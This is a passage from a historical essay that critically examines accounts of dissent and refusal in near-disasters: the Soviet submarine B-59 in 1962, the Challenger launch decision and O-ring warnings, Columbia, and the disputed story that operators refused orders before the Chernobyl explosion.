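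Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, gave the best-known account. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions, with temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting from the bad air. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow and thought war might already have begun. Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting, "We're going to blast them now!" He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov describes no vote or refusal.

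As far as anyone knows, Arkhipov spoke about these events in public only once, in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997). He was plainly annoyed by a newspaper article that had used Orlov's story two years earlier, and he regarded it as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He places the danger after the submarine had surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the small raised structure from which officers command a surfaced submarine, and fired their cannon. He says the commander could have reacted by ordering an emergency dive. Once they were under water, he says, "that is war," and nobody would have asked whether the planes had been firing at the submarine or past it.

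But a plane had switched on its searchlights just before it fired, dazzling everyone on the bridge and leaving the commander physically unable to give orders. By the time he could see again, the shots were clearly going past. Taken literally, Arkhipov's account means that a searchlight prevented a battle. He leaves himself out of the story and mentions nuclear weapons only when he cites the article's headline.

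Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, supplied the missing part of the story in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya, who runs the Archive's Russian programmes. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky believed he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But he couldn't get down the narrow stairway quickly because the signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realised the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

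The torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, who were also aboard, left recollections that the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*. According to Peace News, both say that Savitsky gave the order once while submerged, as in Orlov's account, and then agreed to surface. The planes caused the second scare. This time Savitsky reached the control room and had the torpedo prepared, while the signalling officer got stuck in the tower behind him. Arkhipov saw that an American destroyer, the USS Cony, was using its lamp to apologise for the aircraft, and he shouted down to stop.

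These accounts conflict on whether the preparations had begun. In the version that Peace News takes from Plokhy, they had, but if Ketov is right, nobody in the torpedo room heard the second order. None of the four witnesses other than Arkhipov saw what happened on the tower, and Ketov was not on the submarine. American deck logs confirm that destroyers tracked B-59 and that it surfaced that evening. The witnesses other than Arkhipov agree that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, and all the witnesses agree that he never fired it.

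### Radchenko's doubts

The historian Sergey Radchenko considers even this much uncertain. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), an interview about the current risk of nuclear war, he calls the evidence for Arkhipov's role "not particularly convincing" and "all oral history". The Russian Defence Ministry declassified documents on the missile crisis in 2022, and Radchenko wrote about them with Vladislav Zubok. He had hoped to learn more about the incident from them but found nothing.

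Radchenko adds that this "doesn't prove anything", since a report from the submarine may still exist. Citing him as having debunked the story overstates his claim. He also calls the evidence about Petrov a little unreliable. In his summary of it, he says that Petrov decided not to inform his superiors, which is not what Hoffman reported in 1999.

In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow, which the National Security Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote. The report doesn't mention an incident on B-59. The Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. They had a motive, because few officers would volunteer that a colleague had nearly used a nuclear weapon without orders. But the report would also leave out an incident if none had happened.

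Oral history is some evidence, and more than one person has told this story. But Orlov's version was in print from 1995, before the other recollections became public, and veterans of the same brigade had decades to compare memories. It seems likely that Savitsky called for the torpedo in a rage or a panic, and that Arkhipov helped calm him. How close the crew came to firing is unknown.

It is also uncertain whether a nuclear torpedo would have led to a general nuclear war. Radchenko argues that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev would have deliberately ordered a first strike, and that Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro suggested one. Their caution could not have stopped a captain who had lost contact with Moscow from firing, but it might have limited the escalation afterward.

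### Arkhipov's rank and the three officers

Arkhipov and Savitsky, who commanded B-59, were both captains second rank. Arkhipov was also chief of staff of the brigade to which the four submarines belonged. The encyclopedia article *Vasily Arkhipov* names Vasily Agafonov as the brigade's commander, though Peace News calls Arkhipov the commander of the whole flotilla. Arkhipov became a vice admiral only in 1981.

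It is harder to establish whether three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire. According to a press report on the National Security Archive's website, Savranskaya says two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky. The encyclopedia article adds that agreement between the captain and the political officer was normally enough, but that B-59 also needed the agreement of the brigade's chief of staff because he was on board.

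But neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions such a rule. Orlov describes a consultation, and the instructions Arkhipov quotes concern conventional weapons. The Archive's 2012 summary describes oral instructions to the captains to use the nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. Soviet nuclear weapons of the period also had no electronic locks, according to Podvig, so a consent rule would have worked only if the officers obeyed it. Savranskaya knows the evidence better than almost anyone, and she may well be right, but the evidence for Arkhipov's veto is much weaker than the confident retellings suggest.

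If the rule existed, Arkhipov could withhold consent. Either way, he could advise the captain as an equal in rank and a member of the brigade's staff. In Orlov's and Ketov's accounts he advises Savitsky, either when consulted or by telling him what he can see from the tower. In the version that Peace News takes from Plokhy, he orders Savitsky to stop, but Peace News also mistakes him for Savitsky's superior. The encyclopedia article cites a book by Noam Chomsky for the familiar scene in which the captain and the political officer want to fire and Arkhipov alone refuses. That scene does not come from Orlov, Ketov or Arkhipov.

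### Lone refusals and shared ones

The popular story has changed little. After the details came out in 2002, the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world", and Michigan Public (2022) repeated the remark. In the headline of *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026), Space Daily calls him the reason most people alive today exist. The Archive, however, now says that he "helped" the captain avoid a potentially catastrophic decision.

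Several other people helped too. The signalling officer accidentally blocked the stairway. The captain of the Cony, William Morgan, told his signaller, Gary Slaughter, to apologise. Savitsky, who appears in the story as the villain, changed his mind and gave the order to signal back. Petrov also had help. The Sun Journal reports that 80 technicians and 40 other officers were in the control room below him. They were looking to him for a decision, so the judgement was his, but it rested partly on checks the crew had made.

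A much less famous incident comes closer to a mass refusal. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. This is a rare case where we know how many could have refused, and the refusal rate was about 97%.

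That figure doesn't apply generally, because the officers were judging that an order was not genuine, which is much easier than defying a genuine one. The order was also only to raise readiness, and Podvig relies on a single book for the episode.

### Luck mistaken for control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has studied how people draw too much comfort from events like these. One common claim is that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions because governments had perfect control over their weapons and crises. Pelopidas told CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, that testing this claim first requires separating the cases that control can explain from those that required something else, which he calls luck. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, points out that political and military leaders had long admitted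 the role of luck, but scholars had not accounted for it.

The outcome on B-59 looks mostly like luck, since the signalling officer got stuck in the tower by accident. In *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, Plokhy likewise credits the world's survival of the whole crisis to "sheer luck" more than to anything else. A rule that three officers must consent would count as control, but if the encyclopedia article is right about why the third signature was necessary, B-59 had that protection only because Arkhipov happened to be aboard.

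The 1983 alarm is a more mixed case. The three levels of assessment and the policy of waiting for explosions were deliberate safeguards, and Podvig thinks they mattered most. But he also says it helped that Soviet operators didn't trust their equipment, which nobody had planned. A more reliable warning system would have produced fewer false alarms, but officers might have been readier to believe each one.

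In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas argues that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is itself a danger. The refusal stories can feed this overconfidence if people who hear them start to count on another Petrov.

Even if luck has helped prevent nuclear war, some stories of close calls may be untrue. In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. Pelopidas reviewed the episode in a workshop with people who knew about it. Podvig, citing that work, reports that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter confirmed Yeltsin's claim. Some evidence suggests that, the day after the launch, officials showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked.

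## The Challenger launch, a documented warning that was overruled

Few overruled warnings are as well documented as the one before Challenger's last flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, took sworn testimony from both sides within a month of the accident. The witnesses knew how the flight had ended and had reasons to defend themselves, but they agree on most of the events, and the engineers' charts from the night before the launch survive.

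The testimony also shows that the objection succeeded for part of the evening, when the company that made the boosters officially opposed launching and a senior NASA engineer said he would not launch against its advice.

### The joint

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site like tin cans, as Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) puts it. At each joint, the rim of one segment slotted into a groove in the rim of the other. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, ran round the joint to keep the burning gas inside. The primary ring was supposed to seal the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup.

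The rings had to move to seal. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, described the sequence to the Commission. At ignition, the rising pressure pushes the primary ring across its groove and squeezes it into the narrow gap between the metal parts. But the same pressure bends the joint, which widens the gap. If the primary ring seals too late, the secondary ring may no longer be touching the metal it is meant to seal.

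Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, had estimated that if the primary ring failed during the first 170 milliseconds, the secondary ring would very probably seal. Over the next 160 milliseconds a seal became less likely, and after that the secondary ring would probably not seal.

Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, based his case partly on tests of this effect. *Pre-Disaster Background*, his account, describes how Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F (38°C) the ring kept contact throughout. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) for more than ten minutes.

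### How the damage became acceptable

The first sign of trouble came after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had blown past a primary ring, which they call blow-by. NASA continued the flights even after December 1982, when it classed the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that the joint had no reliable backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster in the 1990s, named this process the normalization of deviance. According to Michigan Public's summary of her account, NASA kept flying with a risk it knew about and was studying, because the risk had not yet caused a disaster. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, quotes a similar passage from Adam Higginbotham's 2024 history of the accident, in which the engineers gradually expand what they consider an acceptable risk.

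One calculation shows how they could do this without feeling reckless. On a flight in January 1985, hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.038 inches. In tests, rings with 0.125 inches cut away had still sealed, so the safety margin seemed to be about three (0.125 ÷ 0.038 ≈ 3.3). Boisjoly himself told the Commission that the margin against erosion was sufficient. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. The calculation also assumed that the ring would seal promptly, so it could not show whether a cold ring would.

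So the people who objected in January 1986 had also accepted the risk in ordinary weather. One of the charts Boisjoly presented that night gave his grounds for continuing to fly, which he called his "comfort basis". This makes it harder to blame the disaster on bad managers alone. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Challenger* also questions the popular explanation that managers took a calculated gamble under pressure to launch.

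The January 1985 flight had followed record cold, and its O-rings were at an estimated 53°F (12°C) at launch. When Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards, he found black grease between the rings. He told NASA's review boards that he blamed the cold. By Boisjoly's account, NASA managers insisted on softer wording each time the presentation went to a higher board. The final version listed the cold as making blow-by more likely and described the condition as acceptable. His own managers then considered the results of tests on cold rings too sensitive to share, and NASA did not see them until July.

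That month, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, that a failure in one of these joints would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task team but gave it few people, and in October Boisjoly complained that a purchase order had to go through six to eight people. NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the O-rings. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the Commission found that the officials above him didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

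### 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Larry Wear, a NASA manager at Marshall, was the first to ask about the cold. He asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the forecast, and the question reached the plant in Utah. Bob Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the boosters, called the engineers together at about 2.30 p.m. Florida time. He later recalled that they were "very adamant about their concerns" because the forecast was far below any temperature for which they had data.

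At about 4 p.m. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald found that forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Lund and to have the engineers recommend a minimum temperature. He said it should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

At a first telephone conference, at 5.45 p.m., two NASA managers interpreted the same presentation differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed examining. Reinartz told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

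The main conference began at 8.45 p.m., with about thirty people listening in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers had had less than an hour to prepare fourteen charts, Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting*, and had written many by hand. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and those had let through the most soot. Lund presented the recommendation to wait until the rings reached at least 53°F.

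Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the data and complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule the night before a launch. Ebeling remembered him saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that they were quoted out of context.

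At about 10.30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer, but the caucus lasted half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnie Thompson, another engineer, walked round the table and sketched the joint for the executives, then gave up when he saw he wasn't persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot but didn't persuade them either.

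Forty years after the launch, Michigan Public described four engineers as having insisted that it was too risky. But in 1986 Boisjoly and Thompson both told the Commission that they were the only two who kept arguing. Boisjoly added that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, so the others probably agreed with them but said little.

The four executives then talked among themselves. Mason and two vice presidents were ready to launch, but Lund hesitated. Mason asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund gave way. At 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

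### Overruled by some managers, unheard by others

The engineers met the first three of the four conditions for a stop. They noticed the danger, objected, and prevailed. Lund and Kilminster both adopted their objection, and Hardy said he would respect it, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. But the halt did not last, because the company's own executives lifted it that same evening.

A veto works only if its holder is willing to use it against someone who matters to them. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". According to Michigan Public, the booster contract was worth $800 million and was up for renewal that year. Mason denied that Hardy's remark affected him much, but thought it might have affected the engineers. Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed.

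After the caucus, the remaining objections went no higher. Hardy and Mulloy knew Thiokol had first advised against launching, but they had not heard the argument in Utah because all the sites had muted their lines. Nobody told them the engineers still disagreed. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who was in the room, told Michigan Public that he feels most guilty about not saying, when the line reopened, that there was a dissenting view.

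McDonald kept arguing in Florida. He told the NASA managers beside him that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to fly. They answered that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Many people now remember McDonald for refusing to sign the launch recommendation, but his refusal did not stop the launch because Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it from Utah. Mulloy said that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway.

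At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich by phone about the ships that would recover the used boosters from a rough sea, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained to the Commission that managers at his level had resolved the matter and that the launch broke no existing rule. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, objected that if he had just argued for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

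Early the next morning, William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned of Thiokol's first recommendation and saw the fax that replaced it. He didn't pass this on either, because he was outside the chain of command for launches. Rogers later asked four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol objected, and all four said they had not.

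The officials might not have stopped the launch even if they had been fully informed. The launch director testified that he would have stopped it, and the Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have gone ahead, but both were judging in hindsight. Hardy and Mulloy heard the engineers' full case the evening before the launch and were not persuaded.

### Who had to prove what

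Boisjoly testified that the meeting had reversed the burden of proof. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters weren't ready.

Lund, who had changed his vote, gave the Commission the same explanation. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He noticed only some days after the meeting that the burden of proof had been reversed.

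Reversing the burden of proof can change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose everyone agrees on a 10% chance of disaster. If the engineers must show that the launch is safe, the shuttle stays on the ground, but if they must show that it will fail, the shuttle flies, because they can't show either. Boisjoly pointed out that under NASA's usual practice, Mulloy's own judgment that the data were inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch.

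Mulloy thought Thiokol had to justify its proposed temperature limit for the joint. The shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules, which had no such limit, and Thiokol wanted to add one overnight. He also told the Commission that he always probed his contractors' reasoning. But as Boisjoly noted, NASA accepted Thiokol's changed recommendation without similar questions.

Boisjoly thought his managers had acted within their authority. He told the Commission that he believed in management's right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He had given his advice and saw no point in doing more. The year after the accident, he said he had no regrets because he had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. Ebeling told a reporter three weeks after the accident that he could have done more, and he felt guilty for thirty years.

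### How strong the warning was at the time

NASA's managers had some reasonable objections to the engineers' case, mainly that another flight, in October 1985, had also had blow-by although its O-rings were at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on the cold flight was blacker and covered a much larger area. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". He said he had been trying to get better data since October.

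Some of the test results also seemed to favour launching. Ground tests with rings at 47 to 52°F had shown no blow-by, and a small-scale test at 30°F had not leaked. The engineers had reasons to discount both results. Before the ground tests, workers had repaired holes in the motors' protective putty, which they could not do before a flight. The small-scale test used a solid block of metal that did not bend like the real joint. These reasons weakened the evidence that the boosters were safe, but they did not show that the boosters would fail.

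The recommended limit was also open to criticism. The engineers had chosen 53°F because it was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, even though that flight had shown the worst blow-by. Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman, called the recommendation peculiar, since engineers normally use analysis to decide how far beyond past experience they can safely go. Lund replied that he was being conservative because there were people aboard.

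McDonald's position was also less clear than the popular story suggests. During the conference he remarked that the secondary ring was in the right position to seal. He meant this as one consideration among several, and also said that cold was bad for both rings. Hardy took the remark as support for launching, and it briefly confused even Boisjoly. When Rogers asked McDonald whether he had made his opposition clear before the caucus, he answered, "I never said I was opposed to the launch", though he had agreed with the recommendation to wait.

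Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, identified the basic difficulty in an exchange with Boisjoly. The boosters had six of these joints, and only one failed. If Boisjoly had somehow proved that the cold would make them all fail, Feynman said, he would have been wrong about five of them. He then asked whether the real point was that the probability of failure had risen to an intolerable level, and Boisjoly agreed.

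Boisjoly was not certain the launch would end in disaster. That morning he told Thompson that he hoped the flight would be safe, but also hoped the recovered seals would be burned almost all the way through, because then someone with authority might finally stop the flights until Thiokol had fixed the joints.

The records of earlier flights contained better evidence than anyone presented that night. The engineers' table of O-ring temperatures included only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F, and both had blow-by. Judging from those two alone, temperature seems to make little difference. Lund told the Commission that ten booster motors fired at temperatures between those two, all without blow-by, had made the data less conclusive.

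Including every flight changes this. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Leaving out the undamaged flights, which had all been warm, again meant selecting cases by their outcome.

In a 1989 article, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the 23 earlier launches with usable data and found strong evidence that temperature mattered. University of Waterloo course notes use their analysis to show the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more at 31°F, the figure they used for Challenger's launch, and at 2% or more at 60°F. So even with all the data, the best prediction would have been that Challenger would probably survive, though most people would still call a 13% chance of killing seven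 people intolerable.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' charts and argued that a single graph of damage against temperature, covering every flight, would have made the danger obvious. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. They also said the engineers lacked the data for a proper graph that night. The reply seems fair, given that the engineers had an hour to prepare, although a simple count of flights with and without damage might still have helped them.

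### Whether heeding such warnings would cost too much

*Hindsight bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses Challenger to argue that, in hindsight, people underestimate the cost of preventing disasters. Nobody knew beforehand that the O-rings would be the part to fail, so NASA would have had to attend to every warning that seemed equally severe, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings alone.

*Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, argues that this is wrong because no other warning was as severe: nothing else made an engineer so angry the day before the launch. It also cites unnamed historians as saying that NASA had never before launched against a major contractor's explicit advice.

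The testimony gives each side some support. Mulloy told the Commission that the shuttle had numerous other Criticality 1 systems, and Hardy said the discussion that night resembled many earlier ones about readiness to fly. But Thompson couldn't recall another occasion when Thiokol's managers had overruled its engineers. Rogers asked Mulloy whether he remembered any other dispute so late about a Criticality 1 problem, and Mulloy said no, though the rest of his answer suggests he may have misunderstood the question.

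Yudkowsky's argument works better for 1985 than for the night before the launch. In 1985 Boisjoly's memo was one worry among many about a complicated machine, and grounding the shuttle for every such memo might have ended the programme. By the evening of 27 January, NASA had a written recommendation from the manufacturer against one particular launch, because of cold weather that would pass. Cecil Houston, a NASA manager in Florida, thought the mornings would be in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

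If waiting for 60°F cut the chance of disaster from 13% to 2%, as later estimates suggest, each postponement would have prevented 0.11 disasters on average, so NASA would have had to heed roughly nine such warnings to prevent one disaster. About eight of those delays would have looked unnecessary afterwards, but saving seven lives and a spacecraft would have justified delays of a few days each. The calculation uses the lowest values the statisticians gave, and nobody had done their analysis in 1986.

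Mulloy's remark about April is partly an argument like Yudkowsky's. He was thinking about the burden of applying a 53°F limit to every launch, including the 24 a year that NASA hoped to make from California, where mornings are often cool. That burden would indeed have been heavy, but NASA could have delayed this one launch and decided on a permanent rule later.

### Rockwell and the ice

NASA received another warning from a major contractor on the same morning, in addition to the one about the O-rings. Workers had left water running on the launch pad to stop the pipes from freezing, and by 2 a.m. ice covered much of the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew (the orbiter), feared that flying ice would damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles.

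Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch. The message was weaker by the time it reached the 9 a.m. meeting. Robert Glaysher, one of his vice presidents, recalled saying that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered him saying that the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch.

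The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation about the ice, which did not cause the accident, too ambiguous to count as advice against launching. It also criticised NASA for apparently asking Rockwell to prove that the launch was unsafe, as NASA had done with Thiokol.

This supports Yudkowsky to some extent. If ice had destroyed the orbiter, Petrone's instruction would now be the famous warning, and few people might know about the O-ring dispute. But Thiokol's warning was more severe at the time. Thiokol gave a temperature limit and had photographs of damage from an earlier flight, whereas Rockwell said it lacked the data to predict what the ice would do, and one of its vice presidents thought serious damage unlikely.

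Rockwell's warning also reached Aldrich, unlike Thiokol's, so it is the best available evidence of how the top officials treated a worried contractor that morning. They listened, consulted their own engineers, and launched. A clear objection from Thiokol might well have stopped them, but the Rockwell case is a reason not to assume so.

### Columbia

After the accident, NASA changed its procedures for launch decisions so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch control team. This addressed the problem that some officials hadn't heard the warning, but it could not make anyone act on a warning they had heard.

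On 16 January 2003, foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had damaged shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. This was the process Vaughan had described. During the flight, NASA's engineers made three separate requests for images of the wing from military telescopes or satellites to see how bad the damage was. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they could find no formal requirement for the images. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven people aboard.

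The accident investigators concluded that the engineers once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. To do so they needed the images, which they couldn't get without first showing a need for them. The investigators also blamed organisational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion" (quoted by Michigan Public). The images might not have saved the crew, since any repair or rescue would have been improvised and dangerous.

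*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* reports that in 1988, years before the accident, the head of mission safety at NASA headquarters and some of the astronauts were already worried about the heat shield's tiles. This was a warning about the general danger and not a prediction of the accident, because the foam broke a different part of the shield, a panel on the edge of the wing.

NASA had also tried to encourage people to speak up. While Columbia was in orbit, Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had asked for the images, wrote an email calling the decision not to seek them wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He mentioned the posters around NASA that told employees to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it.

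## What the evidence says about dissent at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, three months after the Challenger accident, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. In 1983 Soviet engineers had discovered the fault that probably destroyed the reactor, but nobody corrected it. The evidence for this warning is much better than the poor evidence for the popular story, similar to Challenger's, in which operators objected and a bullying superior overruled them.

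The crew were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam could still power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The station had run versions of this test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 without satisfactory results. Yudkowsky and Soares may have meant these attempts when they wrote that the test had been aborted three times. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, supervised the test, Aleksandr Akimov ran the shift, and Leonid Toptunov operated the reactor.

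At 00:28, as Toptunov switched from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 megawatts to about 30. The test plan called for 700. The crew withdrew control rods, brought the power back up to 200 megawatts, and started the test at 01:23.

### The refusal story

In the popular version, Toptunov (or sometimes Akimov) refuses to raise the power after the drop, and Dyatlov threatens him until he gives in. The 2019 television drama *Chernobyl* includes such a scene. Official guides at the station tell visitors a similar story, according to *The Iodine Pit*, a blog post that reconstructs that hour from mostly Russian sources. The post traces most retellings to a book by Grigori Medvedev, which it calls unsourced on this point and partly fictionalised.

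*Chernobyl Notebook* (Medvedev, 1989) attributes the return to 200 megawatts to Dyatlov's "rough pressure". Medvedev writes that Akimov was against raising the power "to the point of nausea" but lacked the character to oppose Dyatlov. Medvedev was a nuclear engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, knew the main participants, and went there immediately after the accident. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote a preface praising his account as competent and truthful. But Medvedev doesn't say how he knew what Akimov thought, and Akimov died of radiation sickness two weeks after the accident. Medvedev also admits that neither Akimov nor Toptunov left any testimony about what they felt as the control rods jammed, and that he is imagining their feelings from his own experience.

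Medvedev also describes a second warning, which almost certainly didn't happen. In his account, about a minute before the test, Toptunov reads a computer printout showing that the reactor must be shut down at once and tells Akimov and Dyatlov, but the test goes ahead. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that examined the computer records. The computer had stored the reactor's readings at that moment but had not done the calculation needed for the printout. Engineers at another station did it after the accident, so nobody in the control room could have read the result.

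Dyatlov spends much of a chapter of his memoir, *Чернобыль. Как это было* ("Chernobyl: how it was"), on Medvedev's errors. In one of Medvedev's scenes, a foreman stands above the reactor and watches the 350-kilogram blocks on top of it jump up and down. Dyatlov replies that the blocks weighed 50 kilograms and that the foreman would have had about four seconds to get out. A colleague wrote to Dyatlov that he had been with the foreman until a minute or two before the explosion, when the control room called the foreman away. Dyatlov was hardly neutral, since a court had sentenced him to ten years in prison and Medvedev had portrayed him as a villain, but many of his corrections are technical and can be checked.

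### What people in the control room reported

Sergei Gazin, a turbine engineer who had stayed on from the previous shift, said he heard no raised voices before the accident. He saw nobody try to replace Toptunov or pressure him or Akimov to raise the power, and he thought such a conflict could not have gone unnoticed. Yuri Tregub, who had handed the shift over to Akimov and stayed to watch, also reported no raised voices, no attempt to replace Toptunov and no disagreement about raising the power.

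Both men were addressing Dyatlov, Tregub in a letter that helps to clear him. Dyatlov wrote to several eyewitnesses after reading Medvedev's book in prison, so Tregub may have been answering Dyatlov's questions. The statements also come second-hand from *The Iodine Pit*, which translates them from Russian books, usually without identifying the book. Its one quotation from the IAEA report is accurate, but the words are the Soviet commission's, not the agency's.

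The trial provides stronger evidence against the quarrel. Dyatlov testified that he was out of the room when the power fell, and the prosecutors called several witnesses to contradict him. None of them said that he had ordered the crew to raise the power, and the prosecutors never mentioned a refusal. They had the records of all the interrogations and, according to *The Iodine Pit*, audio recordings from the control room, which the court refused to play when Dyatlov asked. The prosecutors did have a reason to avoid the subject, since they also considered Akimov and Toptunov guilty and had dropped those cases only because the men were dead. But testimony that Dyatlov had forced his operators to break the rules would have helped their case against him so much that its absence is hard to explain if the quarrel happened.

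There is some evidence on the other side. Tregub told the writer Yuri Shcherbak that Dyatlov was an "untouchable authority" whose word was law. Gennadii Metlenko, who represented the firm helping with the test, agreed at the trial that the crew carried out all of Dyatlov's commands without question. This suggests that somebody with doubts might have kept quiet, but it fits poorly with the popular story, because a crew that obeyed without question would not have refused an order. Boris Stolyarchuk, another operator on the shift, once said that "as I understand it", the others had argued about whether to raise the power. He was in the room, so his remark deserves some weight, but it sounds secondhand.

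The witnesses also disagree about who raised the power. Mikhail Elshin, who supervised the instruments, said that Tregub did it while Toptunov stood by. Tregub said he had only advised Toptunov on which rods to withdraw. *The Iodine Pit* suggests that the inexperienced Toptunov may have worried that he couldn't manage such a difficult task, and that people later described this worry as an objection of principle. That is a guess, but it fits both accounts.

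Dyatlov was inconsistent too. In a passage from his memoir quoted in *The Iodine Pit*, he comes back to find the power already rising, and Akimov suggests stopping at 200 megawatts. In a 1995 article for *Nuclear Engineering International*, he says he made this decision himself. If the memoir is right, one of the men who supposedly refused to raise the power proposed the level at which they ran the test. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, does mention a disagreement that night, but it was between two shift supervisors and came before the crew reduced the power, not when they raised it again.

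There is no good evidence that Toptunov or Akimov refused, and fairly good evidence that there was no open quarrel. Either man may still have had private doubts or objected quietly.

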